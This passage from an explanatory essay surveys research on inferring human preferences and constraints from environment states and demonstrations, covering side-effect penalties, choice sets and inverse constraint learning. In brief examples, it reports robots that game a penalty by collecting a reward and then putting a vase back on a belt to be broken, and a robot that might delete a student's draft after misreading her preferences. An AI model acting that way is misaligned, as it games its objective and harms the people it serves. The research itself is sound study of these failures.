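Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call this behaviour interference and trace it to the baseline, the state a penalty compares with the present one. Their test world is a conveyor-belt restaurant where a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish. Without any penalty, it mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8 out of 1. With a relative reachability penalty and the starting state as baseline, it took the dish off the belt to keep the sushi from being eaten, which would be irreversible, and scored 0.

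The penalty worked almost perfectly when the baseline was the state the restaurant would have reached if the robot had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined restaurant too, so the robot loses nothing by letting it happen. The reachability robot in the train world used this inaction baseline. Its penalty is

average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

where R is 1 if the robot can still get from the first state to the second and 0 if it can't. Suppose the track has ten places and the train can be running or broken at each, which makes 20 states if we ignore where the robot stands. While the train runs, the robot can reach all 20, so the penalty is zero however far the train travels. Once the train is broken, 19 of them are out of reach and the penalty is 0.95.

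The reachability robot took the same route as the RLSP robot, but its reason had nothing to do with Alice. It would protect a train she hated just as carefully. In the battery world, the same method let the train run out of power because using up a battery is irreversible.

Imagining what would have happened anyway has its own difficulties. Krakovna and colleagues reward a robot for taking a vase off a belt that would carry it to destruction. When they used the inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with a world where the robot does nothing, some versions of the penalty led the robot to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in that world. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*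 (2025) uses the same stepwise baseline and penalizes only changes for the worse. But doing nothing can be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

In a revision of their paper that cites the RLSP work, Krakovna and colleagues expected RLSP to interfere in changing environments because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The train result counts against this, because RLSP uses the state on arrival as evidence about Alice and disregards features she did not influence. Their worry still seems reasonable for changes that people start. For example, a cook chose to put the sushi on the belt. A robot that sees only the dish on the belt could mistake this for the cook's goal, as it could with the chopped onions, and try to keep the customer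 from eating the sushi.

### A vase that nobody walked past

In the other world, a vase stands far from Alice's shortest path but on the robot's. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Both robots with penalties went around it, since their penalties don't depend on where Alice used to walk. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could only have broken this vase by taking a very long route, and such routes contribute little to RLSP's sum over possible pasts.

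An intact vase is stronger evidence that a person is careful if it stands where a careless person would probably have broken it. Suppose Alice has walked past a vase 100 times. If she is careful she never breaks it, and if she is careless she breaks it on 2% of passes. A careless Alice leaves it whole with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so its survival favours care by about 7.5 to 1. If the vase is instead in an alcove, where a careless Alice would break it on only 0.02% of passes, she has a 98% chance of leaving it whole after all 100, and the ratio is 1.02 to 1. A robot that began with even odds would be 88% sure that Alice is careful in the first case and 50.5% sure in the second.

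The ratio is roughly eⁿᑫ, where n is the number of passes and q is the risk on each. The product nq measures the vase's exposure. It is the number of breakages to expect from a careless person if the vase were replaced each time. Doubling the number of passes squares the ratio, so finding the first vase intact after 200 passes would favour care by about 57 to 1. The vase in the alcove would need about 10,000 passes to provide as much evidence as the first vase did in 100. These figures change little if careful people have accidents too. If a careful Alice breaks the first vase on 0.1% of passes, the ratio after 100 passes falls from 7.5 to 6.8.

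RLSP therefore correctly inferred little about Alice's preferences from the distant vase, but the robot then mistakenly planned as if she were known to be indifferent. This happened because, with no evidence either way, the weight stayed at the centre of the prior, which is zero. A prior centred on zero also treats liking and disliking broken vases as equally likely, which is implausible for any household. If the prior had leaned even slightly towards dislike, a short detour might have been worthwhile.

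The sampling version of RLSP could help. It produces a distribution of weights, which Shah and colleagues suggest using to make risk-averse plans. For the distant vase, the distribution would be about as wide as the prior. For a doormat that Alice treads on every day but could easily step over, the weights on treading on it might cluster tightly around zero. Both distributions average zero, but only the doormat's is a reason to think that Alice doesn't mind it being trodden on.

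### Where Alice started and how long she stayed

The robot broke the distant vase only when it knew that Alice had started in the bottom left corner. When the researchers had it treat every starting point as equally likely, some of the simulated pasts began at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to the black door runs through the vase. If Alice hadn't cared about the vase, she would have broken it in those pasts. Because the vase was still intact, the robot inferred that she disliked broken vases, so it went around the vase.

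Suppose that a quarter of the possible starting points expose the vase to a 2% risk on each of 100 passes, and the rest expose it to a 0.02% risk per pass. A careless Alice then leaves it whole with probability 0.25 × 0.13 + 0.75 × 0.98, or about 77%, and the ratio is 1.3 to 1. This is weak evidence, but it raises the weight above zero, and a small weight may be enough if the detour is short.

Exposure also explains the other results of not telling RLSP the starting state. Exposure fell for the vase in Alice's way, so RLSP inferred a weaker dislike of breaking it. In the train world, RLSP inferred a slightly stronger dislike of broken trains. Shah and colleagues suggest that some of the added possible pasts start Alice closer to the train, where she would have had more chances to step on it.

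They call the improvement with the distant vase counterintuitive. Alice really did start in the corner, and the robot that knew this reached the more accurate conclusion about the evidence but then did the wrong thing. The robot that didn't know overestimated how exposed the vase had been, and that error led it to act correctly. The improvement is therefore not a good argument for keeping robots ignorant.

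A wrong value for T, the time Alice has supposedly been acting, makes the robot assume the wrong number of passes. If she has passed the exposed vase 10 times and the robot assumes 100, it calculates a ratio of 7.5 instead of 1.2. The researchers withheld the starting point when they tested T, because a robot that knows it often detects that Alice couldn't have reached the observed state from there in the assumed number of steps. When T was too large, the robot stayed careful around the vase because it overestimated Alice's care, which does little harm if she would have minded the vase breaking anyway.

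Assuming too long a T would do more harm with clutter. Suppose an empty cup has been on a desk since this morning, and someone who didn't care about keeping it there would have a 10% chance of clearing it away on any given day. After one day, the cup is about 1.1 times as likely to still be there if someone wants it there than if nobody does. If the robot assumes the cup has been there for 30 days, that ratio rises to about 24, and the robot leaves the cup in place when it cleans. The grids contained nothing like this cup, so the finding that a long T is safe for prohibitions may partly depend on the choice of objects.

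A robot in a real house would have to estimate exposure from whatever evidence it can find. By-products could help, even though nobody wanted them. Worn carpet beside the vase suggests that people have passed the vase many times, though it doesn't show that Alice likes worn carpet.

### Air that nobody put there

People want the air to contain oxygen, and it does. Shah and colleagues use this example to show a limit of their method. The air contains oxygen in spite of human action, so an algorithm that infers preferences from the effects of people's actions would not infer this one. They say this limit matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems.

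If the oxygen would be there whatever Alice did, her feelings about it have no effect on what the robot observes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for the train and the pillar, and doesn't distinguish a worthless feature from an indispensable one. RLSP leaves the weight at zero, which happens to be right for the train's position but would be disastrously wrong for oxygen.

RLSP might even get the sign wrong. People burn fuel for heat, which uses up oxygen. If RLSP's features included the warmth of houses and the amount of oxygen, it could infer a slight dislike of oxygen, just as it inferred a dislike of batteries.

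The example has household versions with smaller stakes. Alice did nothing to make daylight fall on her desk in a rented flat. If she asks a robot to stack forty boxes in the living room, the easiest place may be under the window, where they would block the light, and her past actions may not reveal that she would mind. A penalty for changing things would give the robot some reason to stack them elsewhere, and would also count against removing the oxygen from the air. Change penalties are therefore useful for protecting things Alice values but did not arrange, even though they do not capture why she would use a battery.

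### Whose actions count

This suggests that the robot could infer Alice's wishes from the features she controlled and be cautious about changing the others. To do so, it has to tell the two kinds of feature apart. Reinforcement learning researchers have methods that split a state into a part that actions can influence and a part that they can't, called the exogenous part.

In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) wanted to make learning faster. One of their examples is a mobile phone network whose controller tries to minimize the number of customers with low bandwidth. That number depends heavily on where the customers are and what they are doing, and the weather also affects the channels. In a talk on the same work, Dietterich and colleagues describe a car that learns a route to the office. Other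 drivers determine most of its journey time. In both cases, the learner needs many trials to tell what its own actions contributed.

They write the state as two parts, x and e, and call x exogenous if the dynamics factor as

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a)

where a is the action and a prime marks the next time step. The next x depends only on the present x, though x may still influence e, as rain influences a garden. If the reward is also a sum of an exogenous term and a term for everything else, the learner can drop the exogenous term. They prove that the best policy for what remains is also best for the whole problem.

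When nobody knows the split in advance, their algorithm looks for it in recorded transitions by searching for the largest x that passes two tests. First, once the present x is known, neither e nor the action should help much to predict the next x. Second, x and e together should contain enough information to reconstruct the original state. A robot in Alice's room needs something close to the first test, which checks whether anyone's action made a difference to a feature.

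But the action in the formula is the learner's own. For the phone network, the customers and the weather are both exogenous, although the network exists to serve the customers. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the coats that Alice hangs on high hooks would be exogenous, and so would the sunset. The distant vase belongs to the part of the state that the robot controls, because the robot can break it, even though Alice had almost no effect on it.

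Later work mostly keeps this point of view. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) treats demand as exogenous to a system that manages stock. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) goes further and assumes that exogenous factors have no influence on the reward. That is convenient for a learner choosing its own actions, since it can't change those factors anyway. Using the same assumption to infer Alice's wishes would repeat the oxygen mistake, because it would treat whatever she couldn't influence as something she doesn't care about.

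Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, start from a known split between the controllable and exogenous parts of the state and show how much it helps a learner. For example, a small investor chooses how many shares to hold but doesn't affect the price, and a dam operator chooses how much water to release but not how much flows in. The learner doesn't need to explore the exogenous part, because it sees prices and inflows whatever it does. If it also knows how the controllable part responds to its actions, the main term in the bound on its losses while learning shrinks from H²√(S•S◇AK) to H²√(S•K). Here H is the number of steps in an episode, K the number of episodes and A the number of actions, while S• and S◇ count the exogenous and controllable states. With 50 water levels and 10 possible releases, the term becomes about 22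 times smaller.

The dam also shows that the boundary between what a person controls and what they don't can be approximate. Maran and colleagues count evaporation as part of the natural inflow, but a fuller reservoir may have a larger surface and so lose more water. They ignore this effect for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls. A household has many similar borderline cases. For instance, Alice doesn't control how fast dust settles, but she decides whether to leave the window open.

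These methods start from a list of variables, which a robot would seldom have. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) recovers separately controllable variables directly from images by comparing predictions of the next state under different actions. In small games such as a taxi world and a grid with a locked door, the variables it found matched those an expert would have chosen. This method also requires information about which action produced which change.

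With video of people, the question could become what they controlled. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) study models that infer what a filmed person or robot did from footage with no record of the actions. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code meant to represent the action. A second network uses the first frame and the code to predict the second frame. It has to predict the whole frame, including a background that may have changed by itself. It can get information about that change only from the code, so the code ends up including background changes along with the action. For a linear version of the model, the researchers prove that every optimal solution has this problem when the background varies enough.

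They also tested a nonlinear model on video of robot arms. They computed the code from a first frame showing one robot and a second frame showing a different robot in the same position. The second network then drew something close to the other robot. If the code had contained only the movement, the network would have drawn the original robot after the move. The equivalent error in a house would be to credit Alice with moving a curtain that the wind blew or a cushion that the cat pushed off the sofa.

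Lee and colleagues explain why several remedies work, including a small number of labelled actions and an image encoder that responds less to the background. But their analysis assumes that the filmed agent's actions don't depend on the background once its own state is known. People at home often break this assumption. Alice shuts the window because it has started to rain, so the rain and her action occur together even though she doesn't control the weather.

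Other methods measure control directly as empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what happens next. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different results. *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has. It also shows how goals narrow an agent's options, using the example of a footballer in front of an open goal who could send the ball almost anywhere but has only one option if they want to score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to the human. It defines empowerment by the best possible use of the available actions and states that this is not a forecast of what the person will do.

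By that standard, Alice had plenty of control over the distant vase, since she could have crossed the room and smashed it. But its survival is weak evidence that she wanted it intact, because she had no reason to go there if she was indifferent to it. Potential control is therefore the wrong quantity for interpreting a room, although it may be a good one to protect. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that tries to increase the human's empowerment without estimating a reward. Such an assistant would have good reason to preserve the oxygen, since Alice can do very little without it. It might be less reliable at preserving particular objects. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another, so swapping the sushi for a vase might not reduce Alice's empowerment.

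To judge how much it can learn about Alice from a feature, the robot needs to know how much the feature's probability depends on her wishes. RLSP already simulates her behaviour under a candidate reward, so a robot could run the simulation for many candidates and compare the results. A train on a ten-place track would be at the north corner about 10% of the time under all of them. In the earlier calculation, the exposed vase's chance of surviving ranges from 13% to 100%, depending on how much Alice cares, while the range for the vase in the alcove is only 98% to 100%. If the range is narrow, the robot can learn almost nothing about her from the feature, and it could then act cautiously or ask.

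Caution would also have a drawback here. Cobwebs on a ceiling Alice can't reach would be there whether she liked them or not, so the range is narrow and the robot leaves them alone, even though she may have wanted them gone for years.

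## An untrodden carpet: what the person could have chosen instead

Jeon and colleagues describe a place that people can cross by a paved path or over a pristine carpet. A robot that has never seen anyone cross can still reasonably infer that people kept off the carpet on purpose and that it should do the same. This inference holds only if people could have walked on the carpet. If a locked gate had shut it off all year, or if someone had unrolled it that morning, it would be just as clean, and the robot could learn nothing from its condition about whether people mind footprints.

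A person's choice set consists of the options they had when a feature came about or stayed in place. Jeon and colleagues argue that a robot can treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from such a set, even when nobody lists the options. Someone who switches the robot off could have left it running. Someone who tells it not to go into the water could have told it to stand still, so standing still is probably not what they want.

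### Turning a clean carpet into a choice

Their formalism has two ingredients. One is the choice set, C. The other is a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to the trajectories it stands for. The robot needs ψ because a reward function scores trajectories and can't score a sentence or an off switch directly. The probability that a person picks option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × average reward of ψ(c)) / Σ exp(β × average reward of ψ(c′)), over every c′ in C

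This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with the denominator written out. The choice set matters because the denominator includes every option the robot's model gives the person.

When the evidence is the state of a room, the person's options are the states the room could be in. The function ψ maps each state to all the past behaviours that would have led to it, weighted equally. A clean carpet therefore maps to all the ways people could have spent the last T steps without treading on it.

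RLSP considers the same pasts but adds up their probabilities, whereas the choice version averages their rewards and then compares states. Suppose Alice has crossed five times, the path and the carpet are equally long, and she is indifferent. Only one of the 32 possible sequences of crossings leaves the carpet clean, so RLSP gives the clean carpet a probability of 1/32. The choice version compares only two states, clean and trodden, so it gives the clean carpet a probability of 1/2.

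Suppose that each crossing of the carpet reduces Alice's reward by two units, with β = 1. RLSP's probability of a clean carpet rises to 0.53, which is 17 times what it would be if she didn't care. In the choice version the probability rises to 0.99, but the corresponding ratio is just under 2 and could never exceed 2, because an indifferent Alice already picks the clean state half the time. If the robot distinguished six states, by the number of times someone had trodden on the carpet, the limit would be 6. It seems wrong for the strength of the evidence to depend on how finely the robot divides up the carpet's possible states. RLSP handles this case better because it takes into account how easily a carpet gets dirty. The choice version has the advantages that one formula covers instructions, off switches and rooms, and that the designer has to write down what else the person could have done.

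Jeon and colleagues let C contain all possible states, including any that nobody could have reached. No past leads to such a state, so ψ has nothing to average and the formula gives no value. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) narrows the set to the states the person could have reached in T steps. If a locked gate protected the carpet, the only state left is the clean one. Its probability is 1 whatever Alice wants, so the robot correctly learns nothing. RLSP gets the same answer by giving impossible pasts a probability of zero.

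Both methods need to know what people could have reached, but the gate may be open when the robot arrives. Jeon and colleagues call implicit choice sets "risky" because nobody observes them, so the robot may get them wrong.

### A pillar that the owner may have wanted gone

The pillar in the middle of the room shows how much depends on this. Suppose that keeping it is worth +1 to the owner if she likes it and −1 if she dislikes it, that removing it is worth 0, and that β = 2. If she could have removed it, the probability that she keeps it is

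e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 if she likes it

e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁰) = 0.12 if she dislikes it

A robot that starts out 50% sure that a person likes a pillar becomes 88% sure when it sees that she left the pillar standing but could have removed it. If she could not have removed it, the pillar would be there whether or not she liked it, so the robot stays at 50%.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether removal was possible and gives it even odds. It averages the two cases. An owner who likes the pillar keeps it with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.94, and one who dislikes it keeps it with probability 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56. The robot's probability that she likes it is 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.56), or 63%.

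The robot's estimate ends up a third of the way from 50% to 88%, rather than halfway at 69%, because a standing pillar is also evidence that nobody could remove it. Owners would have removed half of all removable pillars and none of the others, so the probability that removal was possible falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

| Robot's prior probability that removal was possible | Belief that the owner likes the pillar |
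|---|---|
| 100% | 88% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 0% | 50% |

A missing pillar would be better evidence. If the robot finds only a patch of new plaster on the ceiling, it knows that the pillar could be removed. The odds are then 7.4 to 1 that the owner disliked the pillar, whatever the robot believed beforehand about her options. In general, a change proves that the person was able to make it, but people may leave something alone because they can't change it.

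Economists have the same difficulty with data on what people buy. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) point out that we learn nothing about people's preferences from a choice with only one option. Their method normally assumes that everyone had at least two options. It can also work if the researcher knows only an upper limit, below 100%, on the chance that someone had just one, though the data become less informative as that limit rises.

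### When the robot has the wrong list

Freedman and colleagues studied how much harm a mistaken choice set does. In their opening example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts in dull packaging and a smaller, more expensive pack in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

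They classify mistakes by whether the robot's list omits real options, includes unreal ones, or both, and by whether the best option on either list was open to the person. They exclude cases where the person does something not on the robot's list, because the robot can then tell that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

In the experiments, a simulated person showed the robot the best route in her choice set across a 20-by-20 grid containing lava. The robot inferred her reward function using a different choice set, then planned its own route. Regret is how much worse the robot did, by her true reward function, than it would have with the right choice set. The averages come from 24 trials of each kind of mistake, spread over four grids.

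| Robot's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often planned an equally good route anyway. The first two averages cancel exactly because, if the robot and the person swap lists, a list that was too short becomes one that is too long, and the regret changes sign. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero whenever the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely in either order. In these grids, lists that were too short tended to make the robot overconfident, whereas in the pillar example an extra option does.

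The large regret in the last row comes from cases where the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that route and several others that are shorter and have less lava. Her choice looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava. A few trials like this account for most of the average. The worst had a regret of 24.7, and the standard deviation was 6.4, so another 24 trials could give quite a different average.

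Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer in doubt should assume a large choice set. If the robot's choice set includes everything the person could have done, and she had at least two options, the set must contain something worse than what she picked, so her choice can't look like the worst possible one.

But the owner of a load-bearing pillar could only keep it. If she dislikes the pillar and the robot assumes she could have removed it, the robot becomes 88% sure that she likes it. Houses contain many things that people can't change, so advice drawn from routes across a grid may not suit them. Even with routes, assuming one extra option can do harm. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and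 this raised its regret to 0.67.

If the list of alternatives people could have chosen is too long, the robot infers spurious constraints because it treats things people merely put up with as deliberate choices, while a list that is too short makes it miss constraints by assuming people had no say in things they did choose. Missing constraints usually do more harm, so a long list may still be the better default for deciding what to leave alone. It would be a bad basis for deciding what people want more of. For example, a robot that used it to design an extension to the house might add another pillar, even though the people living there only put up with the first one.

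### Bob is busy

A pillar either can be removed or it can't, but most limits at home are matters of degree. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob is too busy to clean his room. Nothing physically prevented him, so in that sense he could have cleaned it, but he would have had to give up sleep or work.

When an option is difficult or expensive, the robot can often lower its reward instead of excluding it. Suppose that removing the pillar lowers the owner's reward by one unit. An owner who dislikes the pillar is then equally likely to keep it or remove it, and a robot that finds it standing is 66% sure that she likes it, compared with 88% if removal carried no penalty. If the penalty is three units, the figure drops to 50.4%, almost the same as if she had no way to remove the pillar.

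Lack of time is different because it limits how much Bob can do in total. If he has one free hour a week, he can tidy the desk or scrub the bathroom, but not both. A clear desk and a grimy bathroom suggest that the desk matters more to him, but not that he is content with the bathroom. Since a spotless flat was never among his options, the robot can't learn his standards from what it sees, but it can still learn something about his priorities.

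Ignorance can remove an option without any change in the room, as it did with the peanuts. It can also make someone believe they have an option that doesn't exist. In an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, someone takes a route that might lead to a noodle shop, but the shop is closed. If she thought it was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, she was equally likely to take that route whether or not she likes them. The robot therefore needs to know both what people could do and what they thought they could do.

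Other people also limit what someone can choose. Lindner and colleagues note that their model attributes the state of a room to one person, when in reality many people act at once and restrict each other. Bob might be strong enough to carry his flatmate's drum kit out of the living room, but doing so could cause conflict between them.

Partial limits of this kind may be normal. Barseghyan and colleagues studied households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had picked from a limited set. The researchers could not see which deductibles each household had considered, so they assumed only that it had considered some minimum number. A household that considered at least two out of five can't have picked its least favourite, but it may have picked any of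 the other four. This conclusion is weaker than a conventional analysis would give, but it doesn't depend on guessing which deductibles the household considered.

Watching the same person choose under different limits reveals more. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, recover choice sets and preferences from repeated purchases if there are few possible choice sets or the record is long enough. They applied the method to breakfast cereal and found that ignoring the hidden choice sets can bias the estimated preferences. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) adds that a streaming service can deliberately vary the options it shows, which narrows the range of preferences that fit the data.

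A household robot could do something similar with Bob. If he spends part of a week off cleaning, he was probably short of time before. If he stays home all week and leaves the mess, he may not mind it, though he may just be tired. The robot could also offer to clear one shelf and see whether he keeps it clear.

### Wishes and limits that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot could not infer Bob's preferences from his behaviour alone, even if it knew what he would do in every situation. Watching him in more rooms therefore doesn't help. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns wishes into behaviour, including habits, biases and blind spots. The robot observes only the behaviour and has to infer both. They prove that any reward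 function fits the behaviour when combined with the right planner. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, Bob might want nothing and act from blind habit, or he might want to do exactly what he does at each moment, for its own sake. Either explanation requires little more than a description of his behaviour. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image. A Bob who likes a tidy room and is fairly good at getting what he wants would behave the same way as a Bob who hates tidy rooms and is fairly good at getting the opposite of what he wants. The second explanation takes only slightly longer to write down. To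 rule it out, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people want or how they reason and can't come from observation alone.

Critics have questioned the claim about simplicity. A sensible account of Bob is surely complicated, but so is Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is far from the simplest. This criticism doesn't apply to the mirror image, which is about as simple as the sensible account, however complicated that account is.

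The result also applies only to mental limits, such as ignorance, inattention and habit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot knows the environment perfectly, so it already knows whether the pillar holds up the roof. A structural drawing can settle that, and a diary can help show whether Bob had a free evening.

The assumptions that rule out the absurd explanations can be fairly weak. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to infer a planner and reward functions together from simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. When the network started as a near-optimal planner, the rewards it inferred were good enough to earn 86% of the maximum on average, compared with 3% without that start.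 Treating everyone as Boltzmann-rational, without learning their biases, gave 80%. Most of the benefit therefore came from assuming that people are roughly competent, and the network lost more through imprecise planning than it gained by learning their biases.

That presumption can still mislead in particular cases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A robot that misunderstood the delay might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Bob, too, may have set aside Sunday for cleaning and underestimated the job. But a mistake can be informative if the robot knows what kind it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards they preferred. An over-optimistic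 person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the robot which reward is larger.

The accuracy of these assumptions matters too. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can ruin the inferred reward function if an adversary picks the error. But they also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. One condition is that the probability of each choice always changes in a regular way with what the person wants. The owner of the load-bearing pillar doesn't meet this condition, because she keeps the pillar with probability 1 whatever she wants. So the bound doesn't apply to her case, where a mistake about what she could have chosen can reverse the robot's conclusion.

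Armstrong returned to the problem in *Learning human preferences* (2020) and rejected the reading that nothing can be known about what people want. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples as preferences or biases, and an algorithm uses the labels to interpret everything else people have written on the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. A reader's comment on the essay proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of the two. Bob might approve of a photograph of a tidy room but never manage to tidy his own. But approval is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume that Bob's approval is sincere.

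People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann take the frequent agreement between people's judgments as a sign that they share these assumptions. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, for example, subjects saw someone go to a vegetarian café twice, then head there a third time but pass a doughnut shop on the way and eat there instead. The subjects gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person had given in to temptation, although they could have concluded that the person now preferred doughnuts.

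## Places a demonstrator never goes: rule, physical limit or lack of interest

Alice's courtyard has nine paving slabs in three rows of three. Every morning she crosses from the middle slab on the left edge to the middle slab on the right. She always walks round the outside, though cutting across the centre would halve the distance. A robot that has watched her knows which routes she took and has to explain why she never crosses the centre, whereas a robot that finds a clean carpet has to guess how people moved through the room.

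Researchers call this inverse constraint learning. They usually assume the person's goal is known and try to infer what the person will not, or cannot, do while pursuing it.

### From a missing route to a constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a map that leaves out the unknown limits and a reward function for the task. In the courtyard, the reward could be −1 for each move. They apply the Boltzmann-rational model to whole routes:

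P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over every route the map allows. If Alice moves only up, down, left or right and never steps on the same slab twice, there are nine routes. One takes two moves, six take four moves and two take six moves. Z is therefore e⁻² + 6e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶, or about 0.25. The robot predicts that she will use the centre slab on 85% of crossings.

Putting a slab off limits deletes every route over it from Z, which makes the remaining routes more probable. If the deleted routes had a total probability of p, then N crossings that all avoided the slab become more probable by a factor of

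1 / (1 − p)ᴺ

For the centre slab, that is 6.8 after one crossing and about 220 million after ten. Among the constraints that no demonstration breaks, the best one to add has the largest p. The algorithm adds it, recalculates which routes to expect and looks for another.

A method that infers constraints needs a rule for when to stop adding them, because the constraint that fits best always forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the set of constraints small. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the observed ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a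 threshold of 0.1 worked well in their tests.

Adding a constraint reduces this divergence by ln(1/(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on the number of crossings. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore accepts only constraints with p above about 9.5%. Suppose the robot has seen Alice cross once, round the top. With the centre off limits, it expects the top and bottom routes equally often, so p for a bottom slab is 50%. The algorithm therefore forbids the bottom route after a single crossing. But if an indifferent person would break some rule on 5% of crossings, the algorithm never finds that rule, even after 1,000 crossings without a breach, which are more than 10²² times likelier if the rule exists than if it doesn't.

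Counting the crossings would help with both errors. If the prior odds that the bottom route is off limits are 1 to 1,000, one walk round the top raises them to only 1 to 500, and ten walks make them about even. This assumes that each walk is a separate decision, but all ten may reflect one habit.

In a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, every constraint the algorithm selected was real. With fewer demonstrations, it selected more false constraints. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They had learned the reward function from people crossing the same floor when it was empty, so they had some evidence of how people walk without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three squares where there was nothing to avoid.

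### Three explanations for an untrodden slab

Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers anything infeasible or prohibited. They describe a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. One particular car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their algorithm would represent both limits in the same way, which is fine for predicting what that car will do. But a robot driving a more powerful car should still obey the speed limit, while it has no reason to keep its acceleration below 4 m/s².

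Alice may be keeping off the centre slab because she has just sown moss between the stones there, in which case she is following a rule. The slab may have sunk into a hole too wide to step across, which is a physical limit. Or she may be walking round the edge to water the pots and have no reason to cross the centre.

If the demonstrator is watering the pots, the robot has the wrong goal. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* points out that when the reward function is also unknown, many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour.

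| Further evidence | Rule | Physical limit | No interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slab is sound and within reach | Still possible | Ruled out | Still possible |
| Alice goes round even when she is running in from the rain | Still possible | Still possible | Unlikely |
| A visitor with no pots to water also goes round | Possible if the rule covers visitors | Still possible | Less likely |
| A robot that could cross the hole has orders to go round | Likely | Unlikely to be the whole reason | Less likely |

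*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) accounts for physical limits by giving the learner the demonstrator's dynamics. The learner generates trajectories that the demonstrator could physically have followed and that would have met their objective better than the one they chose. If the demonstrator chose the best permitted trajectory, each of these alternatives must break an unknown constraint at some point.

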